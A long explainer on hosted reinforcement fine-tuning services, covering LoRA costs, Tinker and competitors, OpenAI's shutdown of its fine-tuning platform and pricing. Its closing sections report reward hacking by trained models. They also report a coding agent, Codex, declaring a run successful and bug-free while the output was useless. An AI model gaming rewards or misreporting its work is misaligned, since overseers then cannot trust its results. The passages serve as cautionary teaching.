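Giving each customer a separate copy of the base model would waste a great deal of memory. Full training also needs much more memory than sampling, because the training engine stores a gradient and running averages of past gradients for every weight, often at higher precision. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that full training takes about ten times as many accelerators as sampling from the same model. With LoRA, the engine stores these extra numbers just for the adapter, so training needs only slightly more hardware than sampling.

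LoRA also reduces computation. For an N × N matrix W, full training needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient of W itself. LoRA skips the last N² because W does not change, but it adds about 6NR multiplications for an adapter of rank R. With N = 4,096 and R = 32, Tinker's default rank, LoRA needs about 68% as many multiplications as full training.

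Since W is the same for everyone, one loaded copy can serve many customers. The machines compute Wx + s · B₁(A₁x) for a token from customer 1 and Wx + s · B₂(A₂x) for a token from customer 2. Each customer has separate adapter weights, gradients and checkpoints, so Copernicus's training does not change another customer's model, even if both runs use the same GPUs at the same time.

Tinker assigns each training run to a group of machines that repeats the same operations in lock-step. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* calls one repetition a clock cycle. In each cycle, the group computes gradients and updates weights for all the adapters with requests waiting, often from different customers, so it can stay busy even if each customer sends only a small batch or takes a long time to grade answers. But a small batch takes as long as a large one, because every request has to wait for the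 whole cycle.

Other systems share the base model in different ways. *MinT* trains one adapter at a time on each group of machines, then swaps in the next. Mind Lab argues that a single customer's rollouts usually contain enough tokens to keep the machines busy. Yu and colleagues combine many customers' requests for sampling, which takes most of the time, but they also update the adapters one at a time.

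Results from Yu and colleagues at Huawei suggest that sharing can save a lot of time if customers do not have to wait for one another. On search-agent tasks with a 14-billion-parameter model, their system took 3.7 hours, while two arrangements that trained one task at a time took 12.7 and 24.5 hours. They also tried a shared system in which all tasks had to finish sampling before any could continue, which took 16.2 hours. In a test with three tasks, the task with the shortest rollouts spent 23 seconds on sampling and then waited 60 seconds for the others.

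Tinker's lock-step avoids this problem because its clock cycles cover only gradients and weight updates, so one customer's slow sampling does not hold up the cycle for the others. But even good sharing leaves much hardware unused. In the Huawei system, accelerators were still idle 40% of the time with the 14-billion-parameter model and 79% of the time with the 32-billion-parameter one.

### Clock cycles and slow programs

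A Tinker clock cycle lasts about ten seconds, according to a demonstration script from Thinking Machines Lab. A customer with no request waiting when a cycle starts misses that cycle. If Copernicus's grader takes 25 seconds to score a batch, two or three cycles will pass without any work on its adapter.

A badly written script can waste time even without a slow grader. Suppose it calls `forward_backward`, waits for the result, and only then calls `optim_step`. The machines compute the gradients in cycle 1, but the result reaches the customer just after cycle 2 has begun. The update must wait for cycle 3, so one training step takes about 30 seconds. The script above sends both requests before waiting for either, so both fit into one cycle and the step takes about 10 seconds. Over 200 steps, this saves more than an hour.

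If the script waits for an update to finish before it prepares the next batch, it usually misses the next cycle, so each step takes two cycles. Thinking Machines Lab recommends sending the next batch before the current one has finished, so that a request is always waiting.

In supervised training, the script can submit the next batch before the current update finishes, because the answers are already written. In reward training, the model has to generate the answers first. The script can generate the next batch with the adapter from before the current update, but then the answers come from a slightly outdated model, and the importance ratio has to correct for the difference. The script can also send graded answers to `forward_backward` while the sampler works on other questions. This does not make the answers outdated, because the gradients add up and the weights change only at `optim_step`.

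How much these techniques help depends on the task. If sampling takes five minutes per step, a missed ten-second cycle hardly matters. It matters much more for a task like Copernicus's if the answers are short and a string check can grade them instantly.

Thinking Machines Lab advises customers against cancelling slow requests and resending them to save time. A request that normally takes a minute can take much longer when many customers are sampling, and resent requests add to the load. If every request in a batch exceeds the customer's time limit, the run makes no progress. Tinker's software already resends requests that fail for temporary reasons.

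### When a LoRA adapter is enough

Tinker trains only adapters, so its usefulness depends on whether an adapter can learn as much as the full model could. For reward training, most of the evidence suggests it can, although much of that evidence comes from the company that sells Tinker.

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and his colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on math problems from MATH and GSM8K, rewarding correct answers. They compared full training with adapters of different ranks, trying many learning rates for each. Even adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, matched the peak accuracy of full training within experimental noise. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave a similar result, including on competition questions the model had not seen in training.

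The researchers had expected this because reward training provides little information. The model can learn something from every token of a thousand-token written answer, whereas a reward of 1 or 0 provides at most one bit for the whole answer. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number.

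The argument applies only to policy-gradient training with a single reward at the end. If a customer gives every token its own advantage, each rollout can provide much more information, and a tiny adapter may no longer be enough. The experiments covered only mathematics and models of about 8 billion parameters, so they do not show that an adapter matches full training when a much larger model learns to use tools over many steps.

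Research from outside the company has found similar results. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study of LLaMA-7B in which PPO with adapters matched or slightly outperformed full training on human feedback. *SRPO* (2026), which combines reward training with the model's reflections on its earlier attempts, found that an adapter with a rank of 128 reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full training on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. Full training scored 73.3%, so the adapter scored about 1.6 percentage points lower. The competition has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so this is weak evidence of a real gap.

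An adapter and full training can reach similar scores while changing the model differently. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the adapter changed the weights only about a seventh as much as full training did. Full training also changed the input layer, which reads in tokens, and the output layer, which produces probabilities, while the adapter changed neither. The study links those changes to a loss of ability after full training, so changing less of the model may sometimes be an advantage. But this depends on the set-up, since *MinT* also allows adapters on the output layer.

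LoRA has clearer limits in supervised training. Schulman and his colleagues found that adapters learn less efficiently once the dataset exceeds their capacity, and that they sometimes perform worse than full training with large batches. A higher rank increases capacity but doesn't fix the problem with large batches. As a rough rule, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* recommends at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the training answers. A rank-32 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 90 million parameters, which by this rule is enough for about 90,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. A company that wants to teach a model a large body of new material might need a higher rank or full training.

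The customer also has to configure the adapter well. *LoRA Without Regret* reports poor results when adapters cover only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and not the larger layers between them. It also reports that the best learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full training, and perhaps fifteen times for short runs. The *LoRA Primer* recommends 20 to 100 times, and its calculator gives 128 times for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A careful customer would test several learning rates before a long run, because one that is far too low could make LoRA look ineffective.

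### What the customer can export

The customer can download a checkpoint and use it in two main forms, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes.

The smaller form is a separate adapter in the PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) format, which common open-source software can read. To use it, the customer loads the original open-weight model and adds the adapter. A company with several specialised models can keep one copy of the original model and switch between adapters.

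The other form is a complete model. A conversion program from Thinking Machines Lab adds the adapter to the original weights:

W_merged = W + (α / r) · BA

Here r is the rank and α is a constant that sets the adapter's strength, so α / r is the scaling factor s from the earlier formula. The result has the same shape as the original model, with no separate adapter. It works with any software that can run the original, but takes up as much space as the original.

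Customers can also upload the adapter directly to Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. The upload is private by default, but an option in the Thinking Machines Lab command makes it public.

### Other services and open-source servers

Tinker's interface consists of a few simple calls, so other developers can build their own systems to execute them. Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026), who work on the open-source training system SkyRL, see this as the interface's main strength. Researchers often write a new training method for one system, and moving it to another can take days or weeks. With a common interface, the method stays in the customer's script, and only the system that executes the calls changes.

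Fireworks AI offers a serverless and a dedicated version of its service. In the serverless version, as in Tinker, customers share a group of machines and train LoRA adapters. In the dedicated version, Fireworks AI reserves machines for one customer, who can also train all the model's weights. The customer's computer still loads the data, computes the rewards and controls the loop. The customer also has more to decide, such as whether a rollout may continue while new weights arrive. Allowing this reduces the time GPUs sit idle, but parts of the same answer may then come from different versions of the model.

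Full training also requires moving far more data from the trainer to the sampler than LoRA does. Fireworks AI's dedicated service sends only a compressed record of the differences between the old and new weights, which the company says can reduce the transfer by up to a factor of ten. In *MinT*'s experiments, sending only the LoRA adapter made the transfer step about 18 times faster for a model with 4 billion parameters and almost 3 times faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion.

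Loops, a service from the model-hosting company Baseten, runs existing Tinker scripts after the customer installs a compatibility package. Sampling, gradient computation and weight updates work without changes to the code. The customer needs a different access key and has to adapt any code that downloads checkpoints or refers to images by their location. Each model family has a fixed set of layers that the adapter can cover.

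Open-source servers shift more of the work to the user. Griggs and colleagues say that SkyRL can run any Tinker script on the user's own GPUs without changes. The user then supplies the hardware and keeps the server running. SkyRL also lets several users train separate adapters on shared GPUs, so a university could operate one server for many research groups.

*Tutorial*, a guide on Google's developer forum, describes how SkyRL's server handles a call. One part of the server stores the request in a database and immediately returns an identification number. Another part takes requests from the database and runs them on GPUs or TPUs (Google's AI chips). The script later uses the number to ask for the result, so the "future" in a Tinker script is essentially a reference to a queued request.

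Mind Lab has also released an open-source server, and Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows another project that accepts Tinker's calls for training and sampling.

| System | Who runs the machines | Main difference from Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI, serverless | Fireworks AI | Similar division of labour |
| Fireworks AI, dedicated | Fireworks AI, for one customer | Can train all the weights; the customer makes more decisions about the hardware |
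| Baseten Loops | Baseten | Needs a compatibility package; fixed adapter coverage for each model family |
| SkyRL | The user or the user's organisation | The user supplies the GPUs and maintains the server |
| MinT | Mind Lab, or whoever runs the open-source server | Trains one adapter at a time on each group of machines |

Two systems that accept the same calls can still produce different results, because they may differ in rounding, in which layers the adapter covers, and in how they handle outdated answers. A customer who moves a script from one to the other can keep the code for the loop and the reward, but should compare a short run on both before relying on the new system.

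## Which services can be used now, and what does a run cost?

As of late 2026, customers new to reinforcement fine-tuning can no longer buy it from OpenAI, but several other companies sell it. The table lists some of the services whose providers document training by reward.

| Service | Models | Who runs the loop | Where the grader runs | Can the customer take the weights away? | Unit of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
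| Tinker | Open-weight models with 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters | Customer | Customer's computer | Yes | Million tokens |
| Fireworks AI | Open-weight models | Customer | Customer's computer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Baseten Loops | Open-weight models | Customer | Customer's computer | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview | Microsoft | Microsoft's servers | No | Training cost plus grading cost |
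| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Amazon | Amazon's Lambda service, with the customer's code | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The entry for Microsoft is based on its May 2026 guide. OpenAI has since shut down o4-mini on its own platform. Microsoft may retire the model on a different date, so a customer should check that it is still available before preparing data. Microsoft automatically pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000. If the customer resumes the job, no further limit applies.

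The models available on Tinker change quickly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists models from the Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, Nemotron and GPT-OSS families, along with the company's own Inkling models. On 12 June 2026 the company retired every Llama model on Tinker, along with Kimi K2 Thinking, which had been added six months earlier. Customers who downloaded an adapter for a retired model can still use it with the public base model, but cannot train it further on Tinker.

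Not every fine-tuning service offers training by reward. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*, customers of the cloud company Crusoe can upload a dataset, train a LoRA adapter for an open-weight model and download the weights. The announcement mentions neither rewards nor graders. Sawers (2026) notes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that Google and Amazon still offer managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude models, but does not say whether this includes reinforcement learning.

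### How OpenAI closed its service

OpenAI is closing its whole fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers are due to lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027.

OpenAI may have brought the last date forward. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for system administrators dated 1 December, gives 15 December 2026, while OpenAI's own page still gave 6 January on 18 November. The guide lists newer replacement models than that page did, so it was probably based on a later version of the page. It is safer for a customer planning a last job to assume the earlier date.

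Reinforcement fine-tuning ended sooner than either date. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini, the only model the public service covered, and all its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. TecAdmin reports that they were shut down that day, and by 18 November OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming shutdowns. Existing customers could still start supervised jobs on other models, but the public service had no model left for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI also scheduled GPT-5, which was available for reinforcement fine-tuning in a private beta, for shutdown on 11 December.

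OpenAI promised to keep customers' trained models running until it retired the base models. For o4-mini, this meant even a customer who trained a model on launch day in May 2025 could use it for less than 18 months. OpenAI recommended replacing the fine-tuned models with GPT-5.6 Terra, one of its standard models. It also says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but they have to ask its sales team.

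Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 by supervised training can use their models a little longer, until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1. A model trained on 6 January would therefore be usable for about a week. In both cases, customers keep their data and grading rules and can use them to train another model on another service.

OpenAI told customers in an email quoted by Sawers that newer models follow instructions and formats better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so it sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". This is a plausible reason to close supervised fine-tuning, which companies often used to enforce a format or style. It is less convincing for reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI had recommended for difficult reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

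Some customers suspected other motives. One user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, guessed that the company needed the GPUs for other purposes, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Thinking Machines Lab draws nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI about demand, arguing that few companies customised models because no platform was versatile, reliable, fast and cheap enough. Both companies have a commercial interest in their explanation, and neither has published usage figures that would settle the question.

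### A bill from OpenAI

OpenAI charged $100 for each hour of training. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* works through a job that took six hours from start to finish:

| Stage | Time | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the data, including safety checks | 30 minutes | None |
| Waiting for a machine | 30 minutes | None |
| Setting up the training | 30 minutes | None |
| Sampling, grading, weight updates and validation | 4 hours | $400 |
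| Testing the safety of the finished model | 30 minutes | None |

If OpenAI's machines failed, the customer did not pay for the lost work, so a job that trained for two hours, saved a checkpoint and crashed an hour later cost $200. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI also gave a 50% discount at launch to customers who shared their training data with the company.

OpenAI charged nothing for string checks and Python graders beyond the time they took to run. For a judge model, it also charged for every token at its normal rates. The 20-step job described earlier scored about 500 answers per step, or 10,000 in total. TecAdmin gives o3's prices as $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. At those prices, a judge that read 1,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each answer would add $20 for reading and $16 for writing, raising the bill for a four-hour job from $400 to $436.

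A slow judge could add more to the bill through the time it takes than through the tokens it uses. OpenAI warned that grading with a reasoning model might take ten times as long as grading with a model that answers directly. If the judge added five minutes to each of the 20 steps, the job would take 100 minutes longer and cost another $167.

### A bill from Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab charges by the token, at separate rates for reading prompts, generating answers and computing gradients. Take a run of 100 steps. In each step, the model answers 64 prompts eight times, and the average answer has 1,000 tokens. This makes

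100 × 64 × 8 × 1,000 = 51.2 million generated tokens

The prompts also cost money. If each has 250 tokens and the service reads it once for every answer, the model reads another 12.8 million tokens. The training engine then processes the prompts and answers together, which makes 64 million tokens. At the prices of mid-November 2026, the run would cost:

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Reading prompts | Generating answers | Training | Total |
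|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (all) | $2.50 | $30.72 | $28.16 | $61 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | $3.84 | $51.20 | $96.00 | $151 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | $8.93 | $286.46 | $262.59 | $558 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | $28.22 | $281.09 | $309.76 | $619 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $76.80 | $1,280.00 | $2,048.00 | $3,405 |

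For example, Qwen3-8B costs $0.195 per million tokens for reading, $0.60 for generating and $0.44 for training. The totals leave out the cost of storing checkpoints and testing the model during the run.

Thinking Machines Lab prices mixture-of-experts models by the number of parameters they use for each token, which determines most of the computation, so a larger model can cost less to train. Inkling 2 Small has 22 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, but the run costs about a quarter as much. The company built Inkling itself and may also price it low to attract customers.

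OpenAI's price per generated token was within the range of Tinker's. The 20-step OpenAI job cost $400 and generated about 33 million reasoning tokens in four hours, which comes to about $12 per million. On Tinker, the whole run costs about $1.20 per million generated tokens with Qwen3-8B, $12 with Kimi-K2.6 and $67 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that OpenAI's hourly rate was not unusual for a capable model, even though the job cost much more than the $61 run.

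Tinker's prices can rise as well as fall. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), a post on a cloud company's blog, reported that the price of training Qwen3-8B would rise from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens on 17 July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab announced price cuts in October, but training that model still cost $0.44 per million tokens in November.

### What an agent costs

An agent reads many more tokens than it writes. Suppose each rollout has 20 turns, the model writes 200 tokens per turn, and a tool returns 800 tokens after every turn except the last. The final record has about 19,000 tokens, but the model has to reread the growing record before each turn, which adds up to 195,000 tokens per rollout.

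Thinking Machines Lab reduces the cost of this repetition by charging less for text that the sampling engine has recently processed and stored. For Qwen3-8B the reduced rate is $0.039 per million tokens, a fifth of the normal one. If all repeated text qualifies, 51,200 such rollouts cost about $1,100:

| Part of the bill | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reading new text | $192 |
| Reading repeated text | $351 |
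| Generating | $123 |
| Training | $438 |

Without the reduced rate, the same run would cost about $2,500. The actual bill would fall between the two figures, since a slow tool may delay the next turn until the stored text is gone. Either way, an agent with 20 turns costs many times as much to train as a model that answers once. The customer also has to pay for the environment, which runs the tools for 51,200 rollouts.

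Longer rollouts can also require a more expensive version of the model. On Tinker, the standard version of Kimi-K2.6 handles sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, and training it costs $4.84 per million tokens. Training the version that handles up to 128,000 tokens costs $15.40 per million, while the rates for reading and generating stay the same. If the customer in the earlier example used the long version for the same run, the bill would rise from $619 to about $1,295.

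A project also needs more than one run, because the first grader or learning rate may be wrong. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case from Thinking Machines Lab in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B. It prepared the data, compared several training plans and corrected errors, at a cost of $426. A run of the size above would cost about $103 with that model, so the whole project cost about as much as four such runs.

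A better base model can reduce the number of steps needed. According to the same news report, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 steps of reinforcement fine-tuning on an investment-analysis task to match what its predecessor achieved in 200. With the batch size assumed above, those runs would cost $113 on the newer model and $384 on the older one. The company chose and reported this comparison itself, and other tasks may show a smaller gain.

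### Renting GPUs instead

A team could rent GPUs and run the same training with open software. Whether this saves money depends mainly on how much of the rented time the GPUs spend working.

The $61 run with Qwen3-8B would need about $14 of rented GPU time, assuming that a suitable GPU costs $3 an hour, can generate 5,000 tokens a second when it answers many prompts at once, and can train on 10,000 tokens a second. At those speeds, generating 51.2 million tokens takes 2.8 hours and training on 64 million takes 1.8 hours, for a total of about 4.6 hours. Reading the prompts adds little time.

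No team will keep its GPUs busy all the time. The cost rises as they stand idle:

| Share of rented time spent working | GPU hours paid for | Cost of renting | Cost on Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 | $14 | $61 |
| 50% | 9.2 | $28 | $61 |
| 23% | 20 | $61 | $61 |
| 10% | 46 | $139 | $61 |

Renting GPUs is cheaper here if they are in use more than about 23% of the time. If the team's software is only half as fast as assumed, that threshold rises to about 45%. For small models, Huynh estimates that Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as the raw GPU time, which is close to the first two rows. His employer sells cloud computing and competes with Tinker, but the calculation doesn't use his figures and gives a similar result.

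The table leaves out the cost of engineers' time. At 50% use, renting GPUs saves about $34 per run. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs a 40-hour week to set up the system, the team spends $4,000 before the first run and needs about 120 runs to recover it. Later repairs raise this number. A company that trains a small model a few times a year would lose money by renting, even though each GPU hour is cheaper.

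A large model changes the calculation because the team has to rent enough GPUs to hold it. The trillion parameters of Kimi-K2.6 fill the memory of 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The GPUs also need room for the text they process, so this estimate uses 32. A second group of 32 for training brings the total to 64 GPUs, which cost $192 an hour at an hourly rate of $3 each.

The same run on Tinker costs $619, which would pay for 3.2 hours on this cluster. To match that price, the team would have to load the model, complete 100 steps and save the result within that time. An experienced team with well-tested software might finish sooner and save money. For anyone else, half a day of debugging on the cluster would cost more than the whole Tinker run. Newer GPUs with more memory, or weights stored in a more compact format, would reduce the number of machines needed but not remove the problem. Huynh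 also considers Tinker cheap for large mixture-of-experts models and for occasional experiments.

### When sharing machines lowers the price

Whether sharing saves the customer money depends on how much idle time it avoids and how much the provider adds to its costs. Let c be the price of a GPU hour, u the share of time in which a private cluster does useful work, and v the same share on the provider's shared machines. Let m be the provider's markup, so that m = 1 means that the provider charges twice its costs. If both pay the same price for GPUs, an hour of useful work costs

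c / u on a private cluster, and (1 + m) · c / v on the shared service.

Sharing is cheaper for the customer when

u < v / (1 + m)

In the Huawei experiments described earlier, the shared system was busy 60% of the time with the 14-billion-parameter model, so v = 0.6. At a markup of 100%, sharing is cheaper than a private cluster that would be busy less than 30% of the time. The conventional arrangement was busy only 7% to 27% of the time, so sharing would have saved money even at that markup.

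The advantage can disappear. With the 32-billion-parameter model, Huawei's shared system was busy only 21% of the time, and at the same markup the threshold falls to about 10%. A team can also keep its own cluster busier by running several projects on it, or by generating the next answers while training on the last ones.

How many hours a day a team trains affects its costs as much as waiting within a run does. A team that reserves a cluster around the clock but trains for two hours a day uses it at most 8% of the time. On Tinker, it pays nothing for the other 22 hours. Thinking Machines Lab moves machines between models as demand changes, and says customers can send tens of thousands of requests at once without queuing. A private cluster big enough for such peaks would be mostly idle between them.

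Slow graders and tools also make paying per token more attractive. If testing the model's code takes ten minutes, a Tinker customer waits longer but pays no more, because the number of tokens stays the same. A team renting 64 GPUs would waste $32 in those ten minutes unless it had other work for the GPUs.

A private cluster is better for a team that trains almost continuously, already has engineers to maintain the system, or owns GPUs that would otherwise be idle. Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI systems, sees the market dividing along these lines. Voss says a few companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, run continuous reinforcement learning with their own specialists and GPU clusters, while most others have given up training and improve their prompts and tools instead.

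A team can develop its script on Tinker first, where a failed experiment with a small model costs a few dollars, and track its monthly token use. If the bill grows large enough to pay for a cluster and an engineer, the team can use SkyRL to run the same script on its own machines.

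## Which skills do these services make unnecessary, and which remain?

Hosted services operate the GPUs for the customer, and a grader-based service also runs the training loop. The customer still has to judge whether a task is worth training for, what the reward should measure, and whether the finished model is better than the original. The table shows who does the work at each stage of a project.

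| Task | Self-hosting | Loop-based service | Grader-based service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a task | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Collecting prompts | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Building an environment | Customer | Customer | Customer, if the service allows one |
| Writing the reward | Customer | Customer | Customer, in a format the provider accepts |
| Choosing hyperparameters (the settings of a run) | Customer | Customer | Shared: the provider sets defaults, the customer can change some |
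| Operating GPUs | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Reading training curves | Customer | Customer | Customer, with the provider's charts |
| Evaluating the result | Customer | Customer | Customer, with the provider's tools |

### Choosing a task and collecting prompts

Choosing a task takes knowledge of the work as well as of machine learning. *Training an Agent with Reinforcement Learning* is a learner's account of training a model to search a company's code on GitHub. The writer chose this task because their day job included evaluating customer-support agents, and none of those agents could do it.

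The customer also has to decide whether to train at all. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Kyle Corbitt of the training-software company OpenPipe advises getting the best results you can from prompts first. The customer can skip training if those results are good enough, and otherwise use them as the score for the trained model to beat. Copernicus, for example, could put its security policy in the prompt of a strong standard model and count the errors before paying for a run.

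Collecting prompts has become easier, mainly because of public datasets and language models rather than hosted training. In *My first Vibe RL experience*, Raja describes training a small model to draw diagrams with text characters. He had GPT-4.1 mini write 7,200 requests for diagrams, varying the subject, the audience and the level of detail. He needed no reference drawings, because a program would score the results. He writes that next time he would also check the requests for duplicates and a good mix of difficulty. The mix matters because the model learns nothing from prompts that are far too easy or too hard.

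### Building an environment

A task that takes a single response needs little more than a prompt and a grader, but an agent also needs an environment to act in. In *Teaching an LLM to Explore*, Alshehri (2026) used Tinker to train the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer questions from Wikipedia. Each question came with about ten articles, two of them relevant, and the model at first saw only their titles. At each step it could open an article, summarise one or give its final answer, and it received no reward if it had not answered after ten steps. Alshehri wrote this environment and ran it on a MacBook without a GPU.

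Business tasks can be much harder to simulate. The support agent in the first section earned its reward if the customer did not complain again within a week. A training run cannot wait a week for each of several thousand rollouts, and a sensible company would not let a half-trained model issue refunds to real customers. The company would have to build a copy of its account system and a simulated customer, probably another language model, and decide when that customer complains. If the simulated customer accepts any polite reply, the agent may learn to be polite instead of solving the problem.

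Raja used Prime Intellect's hosted service, which is grader-based in the sense used here but lets customers supply an environment. The customer packages the prompts, any tools, the reward functions and a settings file, then starts the run with one command. The customer doesn't have to write a training loop, but designing the package takes as much thought as it would on their own GPUs.

### Choosing settings and running the machines

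Customers of a loop-based service choose nearly all the settings themselves. Thinking Machines Lab's *RL Hyperparameters* identifies the learning rate as the most important. The company gives a range of 0.000001 to 0.0001 for reward training but no default, so a beginner's first guess could be off by a factor of 100. It recommends increasing the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the rate.

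Grader-based services make this easier, though to different degrees. The reinforcement tuning settings in Google's software library for Gemini include the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a multiplier for a learning rate that Google has already chosen. Fireworks AI publishes a table that matches customers' aims to settings, such as sampling fewer or shorter answers to reduce costs. Prime Intellect left more to Raja, who had to try several configurations. A batch size of 128 was too small, but 512 worked. Some runs collapsed until he doubled the learning rate, and others learned nothing because the adapter's scaling factor was too low.

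In its guide to training agents on a managed service, AWS traces almost all flat or collapsing runs to six settings. This helps, but the customer still has to recognise such a run and work out which setting to change.

Operating GPUs is the task that hosted services remove most completely. Self-hosting requires precautions against wasted spending. For example, *CSC490 Assignment A4*, a university reinforcement learning exercise in which students operate the GPUs themselves, tells students to try their code on their own computer or a small GPU before spending credits on large machines. A Tinker customer can also waste money on a bad run, but does not have to rent a cluster before discovering the mistake.

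Some technical work remains even on Tinker. Alshehri's runs hit two network timeouts and a bug in the alignment of the training data. One run crashed at batch 52 and resumed from batch 50, where the script had saved a checkpoint.

Hosting would not have removed the main difficulties described in *9 Lessons I Learned While Doing RL Post-Training for LLMs*, an account of training a 7-billion-parameter model with open software. The account singles out stability, reward design and evaluation as the most instructive parts of the work.

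### Reading a training curve

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 04*, an introduction to reward training on Tinker, shows how little a short training curve can reveal. The script trains Llama-3.1-8B on school math problems for ten steps, with 16 new problems per step and eight answers to each. The company writes that the average reward should rise as the model learns. In the printed output, the average reward starts at 0.070, falls to 0.031 and ends at 0.078.

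With a true success rate of 7%, the average of 128 independent answers has a standard error of

√(0.07 × 0.93 / 128) ≈ 0.023

Answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be if they were independent. The ten values could therefore reflect slow learning or none. In each step, the model also could learn nothing from 50% to 75% of the problems, because all eight answers to each one earned the same reward. An experienced user would train for longer or choose easier problems before drawing a conclusion. A beginner might conclude from the last few values that training is working, or look for a bug that does not exist.

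OpenAI gave its customers more help. It plotted the reward from each grader separately, so Copernicus could have seen whether a rising total came from better labels, better explanations or both. It also stored the model's answers and their scores at each validation, and advised customers to use them to find graders that were too strict or too lenient. But a rising reward may still be misleading if the grader measures the wrong thing.

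### How a higher reward produced worse answers

Alshehri's Wikipedia agent is a good example. The aim was a correct answer, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of the answer match those of the reference. To help the model learn, Alshehri added a bonus for reading the right articles:

reward = F1 + 0.2 × (number of relevant articles opened)

The bonus, which could reach 0.4, can reinforce wrong answers, even though it seems sensible to reward a model for opening the articles it needs to answer the question. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question and never finds the answer. It opens both relevant articles in the first attempt, one in each of the next two, and neither in the last. The rewards are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the advantages are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Training then reinforces everything the model wrote in the first attempt, including the wrong answer.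 With F1 alone, all four rewards would be zero and the weights would not change.

Over 100 batches, the average reward rose from about 0.08 to 0.20. But the model got worse on 200 test questions that Alshehri had set aside before training. F1 fell from 0.152 to 0.123, and exactly correct answers fell from 13 to 2. The model often opened the right articles and then reported that it had opened them instead of answering the question. For example, when the answer was "Małgorzata Braunek", it replied that chunks 4 and 7 had been opened.

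A second run without the bonus reached an F1 of 0.154, about the same as before training. Alshehri then read some of the answers and found that about half described the model's own actions. For the third run, Alshehri told the model in the prompt not to do this and set the reward to zero for answers with typical openings such as "Chunk" or "Based on". F1 rose to 0.172, with 17 exactly correct answers.

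Most of this gain may have come from the new prompt. Many of the unwanted answers already earned zero, so the new rule affected only those that happened to contain part of the right answer, such as a film title. Alshehri found the problem by reading answers to the 200 test questions, so the final score on those same questions may be slightly too high.

The test also showed that the project had achieved little. After three runs and about 36 hours of training, the model was still well behind a simple program that needed no training. That program opened the article whose title best matched the question and gave the title as its answer. It scored 0.246 and got 44 questions exactly right.

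Alshehri concludes that the run with the lowest training reward produced the best model. That is true of these three runs, but their training rewards are not comparable, because each run defined reward differently and only the first included the bonus. The F1 scores are comparable because Alshehri calculated them in the same way on the same questions.

### Why new questions are not enough

A held-out test uses examples that the customer keeps out of training, so it can show whether the model has merely memorised its training examples. To reveal a faulty reward, the test also needs a measure of success that is separate from that reward. If Alshehri had included the bonus when scoring the 200 questions, the model would have earned extra points there too for opening the right articles.

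This happened to Raja, who had never run such a project before. His reward gave one point for the correct format and up to one more for neatly aligned boxes. Within 82 steps, the model scored almost the maximum of 2, and many validation examples also got full marks, but the diagrams were useless.

Raja and his coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, spent several days improving the reward with a collection of test cases. The score again came close to the maximum, and Codex reported a successful run with no bugs in the reward function. When Raja looked at the drawings, he saw that the model had stacked all the boxes in one perfectly aligned column with no lines between them, producing a list rather than a diagram.

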